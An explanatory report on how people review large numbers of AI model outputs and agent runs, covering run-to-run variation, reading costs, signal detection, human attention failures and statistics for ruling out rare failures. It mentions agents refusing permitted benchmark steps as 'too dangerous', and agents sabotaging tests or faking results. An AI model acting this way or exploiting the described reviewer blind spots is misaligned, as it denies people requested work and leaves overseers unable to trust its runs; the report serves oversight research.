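# Interfaces for Human Oversight of Many Model Outputs and Agent Runs

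## What does it mean to oversee many model runs?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. An agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, browse the web or edit files, and that continues from the results. Both are easy to run again. A company that wants to know how well an agent fixes software bugs may give it the same bug ten times, and a programmer who dislikes one draft of a function can ask for four more. Human oversight of many runs means reading, comparing and correcting this output, usually when there is far more text than anyone has time to read. Much of what a person finds depends on which runs the interface shows first, how much of each it shows, and what opens with a click.

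### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the distribution, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Two answers to the same coding prompt may differ only in a variable name, or they may use entirely different algorithms.

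Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 often gives different outputs, even though the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation at temperature 0 to this effect. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of additions inside the model. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is picked. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a test of two small, older models, about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct texts for one model and about 9% for the other. At temperature 0.7,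 almost every repeat gave a new text.

For an agent, one swapped token can change which command it runs, and therefore what it reads next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by agents at 500 real software issues. Two attempts at the same issue typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, run at temperature 0, the task was to add a method to Django, a web framework. The attempts were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

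How much outcomes vary between runs depends on the model and the task. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on office software, the same model scored 0.80 on one attempt and 0.10 on another. Results were mostly consistent in *cua-speedrun* (2026), where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It got full marks every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and only some of the time on two. But an agent may have behaved differently in runs with the same score, so a reviewer who cares how it got its result still has five records to look at.

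### Terms

The Django pair illustrates the main terms. A *sample* is one output drawn from a model that could have answered the same prompt differently. A *run* is one complete execution of a task, here from the request to the finished patch. Its *trajectory* is the full ordered record of the model's reasoning, actions, tool results, and final output. A *trace* is the account of the run that an interface shows to a person, and it may shorten or summarize most of the trajectory. If someone had saved the state of the run at token 93 and let the model continue from there twice, the saved state would be a *checkpoint* and the two continuations would be *branches*. The *reviewer* is whoever inspects, judges, or steers.

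Evaluators also use "sample" in other ways. In *Transect*, a UK AI Security Institute paper on software for reading agent transcripts, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) use it for a task together with its setup, and call each attempt an "epoch". In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide partly from the same institute, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) count each attempt as a sample, so 40 tasks attempted ten times each make 400 samples.

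### Inspecting, comparing, steering

Several kinds of work involve overseeing many model runs. Evaluators run a model repeatedly to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. Annotators who label training data compare several outputs for the same prompt and mark the best one, and training then pushes the model toward their choices, even the mistaken ones. People who manage working agents oversee runs that are still in progress, so a correct judgement may be useless if it comes an hour late.

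A user may also ask for several candidate answers and need only one. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the issues on average in a single attempt. When it made five attempts, at least one succeeded on 52.9% of the issues, and all five succeeded on 15.5%. Automatic tests identified the successful attempts in that study. A person without such tests benefits from the extra attempts only if they choose a correct one.

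Across these settings the reviewer does three different jobs, which go wrong in different ways.

Inspecting a run means finding out what happened in it. A reviewer can fail by missing a fault, by seeing one that isn't there, or, less obviously, by blaming a real fault on the wrong cause. Dubois and colleagues describe 400 runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, that scored unexpectedly low. When the team read some of the poor runs, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. Someone who saw only the scores could have blamed a lack of skill. The cause can also lie outside the model. Transluce, a research lab that builds a transcript-reading tool named Docent, found that a hacking benchmark lacked software packages that the agent tried to use. Installing them raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%.

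Comparing involves a set of runs, and a reviewer can form a false belief about the set or choose badly from it even when every run is legible. The reviewer may pick the worse candidate, mistake luck for progress, or take one output for the model's typical answer, which people are prone to do. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark ten times per configuration, the scores of one unchanged agent spread over 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a new version that gains two points on a single pass may be no better than the old one.

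Steering means changing what happens next: stopping a run, correcting it, or restarting it from a checkpoint. It is judged by the outcome, and a reviewer can fail by stepping in too late, fixing a symptom but not the cause, or spoiling a run that would have recovered on its own. The last mistake is hard to detect afterwards because there is no undisturbed run to compare against unless someone kept a branch of it. A person's control also depends on the limits of their role. In a research run that Pilditch and colleagues analyse, the agent received 57 messages from its human operator, whose job was to resolve operational problems, not to direct the research. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much control a person had.

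### The cost of reading everything

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on each of 100 tasks, and each run is 50,000 tokens long. The runs total 50 million tokens, or 37.5 million words by OpenAI's rule of thumb for English of 75 words per 100 tokens. At 250 words a minute, a comfortable pace for prose, reading them all once would take 2,500 hours, or more than 62 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week.

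The 50,000 figure is, if anything, low for current agents. The 1,170 research trajectories in *IdeaTrail* (2026) contain 92 million tokens of message text, about 79,000 each, or 136 million in total including the formatting around the messages. The run with the 57 operator messages is far longer. Its agent, assigned to write a machine-learning paper, launched sub-agents 79 times, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the sub-agents. Reading that run at the same pace would take about 650 hours.

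These estimates are rough because much of a trajectory is code and program output, which doesn't convert to words at the same rate as English prose, and which a practised reviewer will skim in some places and read closely in others. They also leave out all work other than reading, such as comparing runs. Ten runs of one task make 45 pairs, so a reviewer checking every pair within each of the 100 tasks would make 4,500 comparisons.

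A reviewer with one free week can read 16 of the 1,000 runs. Dubois and colleagues accept that reading everything is impractical at this scale, and suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. This covers more runs, but the reviewer misses whatever happened in the middle of the partly read transcripts.

### Sensemaking

Faster access to the text may change little on its own, because retrieval is only one step in a larger task. Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993) made this argument about document search in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*. The larger task is sensemaking, or building an understanding of a body of material. On their account, a person searches for a representation, which is a scheme with slots to fill, and then encodes the material in it to answer a particular question.

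Their main case is a Xerox team that designed a training course on laser printers in 1989. The course had to cover 21 printers, each with 300 to 6,000 pages of documentation. A lead group spent two months on a scheme for describing a printer by its parts, their functions and the ways they fail. Three groups then spent five months filling it in, each working through about 190 pages a day. Extracting and encoding the data took over 75% of the project. A program could then group similar parts and functions across all the printers, and the designers could adjust its settings and rerun it with little effort.

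The scheme went through four versions because material kept turning up that didn't fit it. Russell and colleagues call such material residue. They use the term "learning loop" for the process of devising a scheme, filling it, and revising it when residue appears. The Cybench team went through a small version of this loop. Its first scheme was a search for the strings "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which caught a few refusals. Reading by hand, the team found refusals in quite different words, and concluded from this residue that it needed a better detector.

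They count the total effort as the sum of finding a representation, finding the data, encoding the data, and doing the task itself. Putting a lot of effort into a representation is worthwhile only past a crossover point. Before that, working by hand achieves more in the same time. A plain text viewer may be the best interface for a dozen short runs, but a reviewer with a thousand runs needs a representation, such as a table with a row per run and a column per kind of failure, and a way to notice the runs that fit none of the columns.

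Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card extended this account in 2005 with a study of intelligence analysts. In *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, Pirolli (2006) describes their work as two loops. In the foraging loop, analysts search, filter, read and extract information. In the sensemaking loop, they build the explanation that best fits the evidence. They move between the loops in both directions, since a puzzling fact can suggest a theory and a theory can lead them to look for more facts. In *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, a set of lecture slides on the 2005 paper, Rojo describes a trade-off in foraging. Analysts can spend their time exploring more of the material, narrowing it to a more relevant set, or reading that set closely. Pirolli calls the model notional, and it is based on observing and interviewing analysts,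 so it is more useful for identifying where an interface might help than for predicting how much.

The best-known design rule for such interfaces comes from Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". A user sees the whole collection, cuts it to a few dozen items, and opens the ones that look interesting. He printed the rule repeatedly, one line for each project in which he had rediscovered it, so it reflects design experience rather than an experimental result. Shneiderman assumed items with known attributes, such as films with a director or houses with a price, but a model run comes with only a length and perhaps a score and some error codes. If a failure doesn't affect any attribute shown in the overview, filtering can remove the run before anyone reads it.

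### Signal detection

Sensemaking theory describes how people work through material, but it lacks signal detection theory's measure of how often they judge it correctly. Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for problems such as spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen, and it applies directly to a reviewer deciding whether a run contains a failure.

There are four possible results. Flagging a faulty run is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound run is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. Suppose 1,000 runs include 20 with a failure, and a reviewer reads them all under a strict, a moderate or a lenient standard for raising a flag:

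| Standard | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 11 | 10 | 970 |
| Moderate | 14 | 6 | 49 | 931 |
| Lenient | 18 | 2 | 196 | 784 |

The theory supposes that each run leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty runs arouse more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap. *Sensitivity* is the distance between them. The *decision threshold* is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer flags. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, sensitivity is

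d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Under the moderate standard the hit rate is 14/20, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate 49/980, or 5%, so d′ = 0.524 − (−1.645), about 2.17. The strict standard gives 2.19 and the lenient one 2.12. The reviewer can tell good runs from bad about equally well in all three rows. Only the threshold has moved.

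The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. The lenient reviewer misses only two failures but flags 214 runs for rereading, of which 18 are faulty. At two and a half hours each, rereading them would take 535 hours. Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a threshold, because the strict reviewer is right about 979 of 1,000 runs, while someone who passed every run without reading it would be right about 980.

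The same arithmetic applies to any new display. If a red warning label raises a reviewer's hits from 14 to 18 and false alarms from 49 to 196, it has made the reviewer more willing to flag runs without making failures easier to recognize. d′ also doesn't cover runs that nobody opened. A reviewer who has time for only 16 of these 1,000 runs and picks them at random will usually see none of the 20 failures, no matter how good they are at recognizing them.

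## Why do people miss rare failures?

A reviewer can open a faulty run and still approve it. Psychologists have studied misses like this since the 1940s, mostly in people who watch radar screens, read medical scans or monitor aircraft systems. People may miss a problem because it is rare, because they have been at the task too long, because they are looking for something else, or because a machine usually catches it and they have stopped checking. It matters which cause is at work, because a fix for one may not help with another.

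### Rarity

The share of runs that contain a failure is its *prevalence*. When prevalence falls, people miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for, even though each target is as easy to see as before. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this *prevalence effect* in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered displays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% of the displays did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

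*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that rarity usually lowers false alarms as well as hits, which suggests that people demand more evidence before they say they have found something. They also seem to stop searching sooner when they have found nothing. In a transcript viewer, for example, a reviewer might skim the last third of a run after twenty clean ones.

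Some misses happen because people press the wrong key. People who repeatedly answer "no" get quicker at it, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains, and may press the key before they have finished looking. People caught some of these errors when experimenters let them correct their last answer. An undo button is a simple fix, but only for this kind of miss.

Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of an urban hospital's screening service. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists there missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Image quality can't explain the gap because the images were the same, but a test session differs from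 a working day in more than how common cancer is. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe estimates that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. In a phone game called Airport Scanner, players searched luggage for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these rare items and 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Something similar could happen with model runs. If 5% of runs fail, those failures may include two common kinds of fault and thirty unusual ones, and a reviewer who catches most failures may still miss most of the unusual ones.

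### The best threshold for a rare failure

A stricter threshold is partly a sensible response to rarity, and signal detection theory can show how much stricter it should be. Suppose that a reviewer's suspicion follows a normal curve with a spread of 1, centred on 0 for sound runs and on d′ for faulty ones. Faulty runs then produce a given level of suspicion x exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as often as sound runs do. Multiplying this ratio by p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence, gives the odds that the run in hand is faulty. Flagging it is worthwhile when those odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for x gives the best threshold:

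x = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ].

For a reviewer with d′ = 2, the results are:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |

If ten of 1,000 runs are faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best policy catches only one of the ten failures and raises a false alarm in about every second batch of 1,000. Keeping the threshold at 1.00 would catch eight of the failures but add about 157 false alarms, so total errors would rise.

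Few evaluators would accept that trade-off. Someone looking for an agent that sabotages its own tests would probably reread 157 sound runs to find seven more bad ones. At a prevalence of 1%, sound runs outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the rarity, and the threshold returns to 1.00.

People don't adjust this neatly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. Wolfe says people have little voluntary control over this behaviour, and reminding themselves that the rare target is important doesn't help much. An interface that displays "misses are costly" will probably not move a reviewer from the second row to the fourth.

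### When rarity makes people stricter about small faults

In some tasks, people apply a category more broadly when examples of it become rare. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to judge milder cases as threatening or unethical.

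If a new version of a model has fewer serious failures, reviewers may start to flag lapses they would have passed a month earlier. The failure count could then stay level even though the model has improved. Mixing a fixed set of old runs into each batch for regrading would reveal the change in reviewers' standards.

Rarity can make people more or less willing to say a target is present, and the direction seems to depend partly on feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* compares the two effects and cites an experiment in which feedback on each answer determined the direction. People who learned after every answer whether they were right became more reluctant to say yes to rare targets, while people who got no feedback became more willing. But feedback can't fully explain the difference, because people who search for rare targets without it still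 miss many of them. The tasks also differ. A dot appears alone in the middle of the screen and people only have to classify it, whereas searchers have to find the target first. Someone who reviews agent runs has to do both, so the same person could plausibly overlook a serious failure on page 140 and judge a borderline remark in the final answer too harshly.

### Time on task

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators missed German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Mackworth built a clock with a single hand that moved in small, regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did no better after that. Psychologists call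 this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

Researchers still disagree about whether people detect fewer targets over time because their sensitivity falls or because their threshold for reporting one rises. *Beyond detection rate* argues that hits alone can't settle this, because either change reduces them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to two 1963 papers. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the threshold had risen, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor, using a version of the clock test, found that sensitivity (d′) had fallen. Later researchers suggested that slow tasks mainly raise the threshold while fast ones also reduce sensitivity, but Klein and Feltmate report recent challenges to the claim about fast tasks.

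Another possible explanation is that people stop paying attention. Someone who daydreams for five minutes produces no hits and no false alarms, and over a whole session this looks much like a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. The difference matters for a review tool because changing the penalties for errors might bring down a raised threshold, but it won't do much for someone whose attention has wandered.

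The signals in Mackworth's vigilance experiments disappeared within moments, whereas a transcript remains available to reread. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiologists, whose images stay up until they choose to move on. Vigilance research therefore applies most directly to people who watch agents work live. The closest comparison for reading finished runs may be going through email. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* suggests that people may become more likely to open malware as they work through an inbox, but it also warns that many laboratory vigilance tasks are duller and less demanding than office work.

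### Looking for something else

In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to scroll through five sets of lung scans and look for nodules, the small white spots that can be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report the gorilla, though an eye tracker showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

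This is *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something plainly visible while attending to something else. The best-known demonstration uses a film of two teams passing a ball. About half of the viewers who count the white team's passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) explains both results by how attention selects what to process. Viewers see many objects at a glance but have time to identify only some of them, and their goal determines which. Radiologists look for small, white, round things, and the gorilla was large and black. Viewers of the film who count the black team's passes notice the gorilla more often.

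Expertise may even make the problem worse. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), professional analysts missed a large gorilla hidden in a fingerprint more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen don't regard this as a flaw, because the gorilla had little bearing on the match and experts are good at ignoring what doesn't matter. That defence is weaker when the unexpected thing does matter, as in some of the radiology studies in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, which used findings that a doctor should report, such as a large breast mass. According to the same review, finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to find a second. A reviewer who spots a failed command early in a run may similarly be more likely to miss an invented result at the end.

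A checklist that mixes specific and broad items can cause reviewers to miss the broad ones. Wolfe and colleagues describe searches in which people looked for specific objects, such as one particular shoe, and for whole categories, such as any fruit. Recognizing a lemon as a fruit takes slightly longer than recognizing a known shoe. When specific targets were much more common than categorical ones, people settled into a pace that suited the specific targets and missed the categorical ones at seven times the rate. A reviewer who checks for "deleted a test file" and "anything deceptive" in the same reading has a similar mix of targets, so a separate reading for the broad item may be safer.

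People also often can't tell when they have missed something. Wolfe and colleagues report that people are bad at knowing where they have looked, and that after looking at a spot for a quarter of a second, they tend to feel they have seen whatever was there. A reviewer's confidence that a run contains no failures is therefore weak evidence that it contains none.

### Relying on automation

Software often does the first check, either by running tests or by having an *AI judge* (a language model prompted to grade or flag runs) read the transcript. If the software is usually right, people may check its work too little, which is called *automation complacency*. They may also follow its recommendation instead of checking for themselves, which is called *automation bias*.

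Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well 40 people at a flight simulator noticed an automated routine's failures. Over four 30-minute sessions, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

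When the same researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, people caught the failures efficiently however reliable the routine was. This suggests that complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention when they have other work to do. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reached the same view, and reported that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it. A reviewer who answers messages while an AI judge goes through a batch of runs is in much the same position as the people at the simulator.

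An experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 showed both problems in one task. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka writes that 80 students performed simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

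In Skitka's experiment, an automated aid gave no alert for six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Skitka counts both errors as automation bias, but a complacent monitor would make the first, while the second requires someone to act on bad advice, so they call for different changes to a display. To catch failures that the AI judge didn't flag, reviewers need to read some of the unflagged runs. To avoid acting on a wrong verdict, they need to see the evidence before or beside it, since a verdict can also bias a person's own judgement.

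The students failed to check even though they distrusted the aid. They guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. Reviewers who read a label such as "AI can make mistakes" learn something that these students already believed. The aid was still worth having, because students who used it responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 without it. Removing the automation would have prevented the new errors but brought back a larger number of old ones.

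### From images to transcripts

Nearly all of these experiments used pictures, dots or dials, and none used the transcripts of AI agents, but there is some reason to expect the results to carry over. Wolfe and colleagues treat proofreading as a search for rare targets, since typos are a tiny fraction of the words on a page and the reader wants to finish. A fault in an agent run can be a rare target too. If it takes up 200 tokens of a 50,000-token run, it is 0.4% of the text. Levari's research proposals were also text. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes security analysts who spend long periods investigating written alerts that are mostly false, which is close to reviewing flagged runs.

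There is little direct evidence on written records. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) noted that nobody had yet studied inattentional blindness in written radiology reports. They gave physicians four such reports to interpret and planted in one of them either a misplaced exam finding or a line from the television show *Doctor Who*.

The direction of these effects is a reasonable guide for design, but their sizes are unlikely to transfer to the review of agent runs. Someone searching an array of letters decides in a few seconds, while a reviewer may spend two hours on one run, and the failure may be a contradiction between two passages that each look fine alone. Plain text also has few features like color or shape to guide the eye, except those the interface adds. If the interface prints tool errors in red, reviewers can spot them easily but may pay less attention to a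 calmly worded false sentence in black.

### Remedies

Telling people to pay attention is easy, but it is one of the weakest remedies. According to Klein and Feltmate, urging had no effect on Mackworth's watchers. A telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. In a later experiment, pauses of 30 seconds every five minutes also reduced it markedly. Better detection need not bring more false alarms. In that experiment people were, on average, best at both detecting signals and avoiding false reports when they were most alert. Rotation lets one person rest while another takes over. This works well for a radar screen, but a reviewer who takes over halfway through a long run has to learn what happened in the first half.

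Misses caused by rarity are harder to prevent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that failed to eliminate the effect: using an eye tracker to show searchers which areas they hadn't yet looked at, making them wait before answering, and showing them half of each display at a time. A bar showing how much of a transcript the reviewer has scrolled through resembles the eye-tracker method and may help as little.

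One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. Experimenters asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, rather than to say whether a target was present. This produced a false alarm on every display without a target. When other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item was a target, the misses returned. An evaluator could still use the first question by asking reviewers to nominate the most suspicious run in every ten, then having someone else, or a test, decide whether each nominated run is a failure.

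A second reviewer might catch failures that the first misses, since Wolfe and colleagues argue that misses are partly a matter of luck. If two reviewers each missed 30% of failures independently, only 9% would get past both. But reviewers share the habits described above, so their misses will overlap, and experiments on paired searching have given mixed results. A second reviewer also doubles the reading, and if a flag from either person counts, two reviewers with false-alarm rates of 5% have a joint rate of almost 10%.

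The remedy with the best record is to make targets more common. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven manipulations in a 2007 study of simulated baggage screening. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was inserting a burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback among the ordinary trials, and it also raised false alarms.

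Becker and colleagues found the same benefit without the extra false alarms. Their volunteers looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, whether the extra ones came in one burst or were scattered throughout, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. This may differ from the 2007 result because a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it, whereas a shape in an X-ray can be ambiguous. Most transcripts are probably closer to the X-ray, so a designer should expect some extra false alarms.

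Airport screening machines in many countries already project pictures of guns and explosives into images of real bags. Screeners who catch one learn immediately that it was fake. Agencies use the system mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, and Becker and colleagues treat it as an open question whether it also helps screeners find real threats. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each image.

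For model runs, the equivalent is a *seeded failure*, a known fault placed among the runs, which can also help measure a reviewer's hit rate. In later experiments by Becker and colleagues with two possible targets, a T and an O, seeding helped people find each letter roughly in proportion to how often it appeared among the seeds. It didn't help them find a letter that was never seeded.

In an eye-tracking version of the task, seeding raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%, even though people inspected no more items before giving up. They left fewer targets unexamined because they looked first at items that resembled the more frequently seeded letter. A final experiment suggested that the gain comes from a sense that targets are common, not from feedback alone.

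Seeds also take up reading time. Becker and colleagues made one display in six a seed. At that ratio, a reviewer with time for 16 runs would lose about three of them to seeds. Seeding short excerpts would take less time, but it would train people to find faults in excerpts rather than in full runs.

Varying the automation's reliability, as Parasuraman and colleagues did, can reduce complacency. Copying their method would mean making the software worse half of the time and leaving the person to catch whatever it then misses. A gentler version would hide the AI judge's verdict on a random share of runs, so that reviewers must regularly decide unaided. Parasuraman and colleagues didn't test that version, and reviewers would lose some of the help that made Skitka's students better off with the aid than without it.

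Of these measures, seeding comes closest to dealing with rarity itself, but it works only for faults that someone has thought of. If an evaluator seeds deleted tests and faked results, reviewers will probably get better at finding those, but no better at noticing a kind of failure that nobody anticipated.

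## How many runs must be read before a rare failure can be ruled out?

A reviewer who reads 300 runs and finds nothing wrong has learned that failures are uncommon, but not that there are none. Unless reviewers read every run and miss nothing, they can only put an upper limit on how common failures are. That limit depends on how many runs they read, how they chose them, and what share of failures they would have noticed.

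### The rule of three

Suppose that a share p of runs contain a failure, and that a reviewer who recognizes every failure reads n independent runs. Each run is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean batch less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

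Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on prevalence is 1%. A reviewer who applies the rule to many batches will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) solves the equation exactly and gets 299 runs for a bound of 1%. The rule is less accurate for small batches. For 16 clean runs, about a week's reading at the pace estimated earlier, it gives 19%, while the exact bound is 17%.

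According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug-safety staff use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a 2026 study of liver cancer, looked for RNA markers that are absent from healthy tissue. Under one of its criteria, applying the rule cut the number of markers whose absence was well supported from 981 to 8.

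If one of the 300 runs is faulty, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

### Correcting for an imperfect reader

If the reviewer notices only a share h of the failures, each run produces a noticed failure with probability h × p. Putting h × p in place of p in the derivation gives

p ≈ 3/(n × h).

At a hit rate of 60%, 300 clean runs therefore bound prevalence at 1.7%. That hit rate is realistic for people reading documents. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite their earlier study of legal review, in which human reviewers found 59.3% of the relevant documents on average, with estimates ranging from 25% to 80%. For unusual failures it may be optimistic, since the Airport Scanner players found only 27% of the rarest items. The table gives the number of clean runs needed at each hit rate:

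| Prevalence to rule out | Perfect reader | 60% hit rate | 27% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 100 | 220 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 110,000 |

At two and a half hours a run, 50,000 runs would take one person about 60 years of full-time work.

Reading only part of each run lowers the hit rate further. If a failure is equally likely to appear anywhere in a run and the reviewer reads 40% of the text, a hit rate of 60% falls to 24%. If the reviewer finds no failures in 300 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 4%.

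The hit rate is also an estimate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide by a known minimum hit rate, which a team would have to establish, for example with seeded failures. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded failures, the observed hit rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 36%. At 95% joint confidence for the hit rate and the failure rate, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean runs is 3.4%, twice what it would be if the hit rate were known to be 60%.

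Seeds are also informative only about failures that resemble them. If a reviewer wouldn't recognize some kind of failure, the hit rate for it is zero, and no number of clean runs can bound how often it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, for any report of zero side effects, how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a batch of clean runs.

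### What triage buys and what it leaves open

Nobody can read 50,000 runs, so evaluators use software to decide which ones a person should read. Suppose that 100,000 runs contain 20 failures. A random sample of 2,000 runs would contain 0.4 failures on average, and about two-thirds of such samples would contain none. If a screen, such as an AI judge, flags 2,000 runs that include 16 of the failures, a reviewer can read those 16 in the same amount of time.

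The reviewer still has to notice them. A reviewer who notices 60% would find nine or ten, about 48% of all 20. Grossman and Cormack multiply the two rates in the same way for legal searches, and warn against quoting the software's share alone because that makes the whole review look better than it was.

The reviewer learns nothing certain about the other 98,000 runs by reading the flagged ones, however carefully. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by imagining two collections with identical flagged items, where the unflagged items are all sound in one collection and all failures in the other. A reviewer who opens only flagged items sees the same evidence in both, so no calculation on that evidence can distinguish the two.

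The remedy is to read some unflagged runs, but a modest sample leaves the number of missed failures very uncertain. If a perfect reader finds no failures in 1,000 of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%, or 294 failures in a pool of 98,000. In this example the pool contains only four failures, and the sample would include none of them 96% of the time. If the pool contained forty, the sample would still include none 66% of the time. Finding no failures in the sample is therefore consistent with the screen having caught 16 of 20 failures or 16 of 310.

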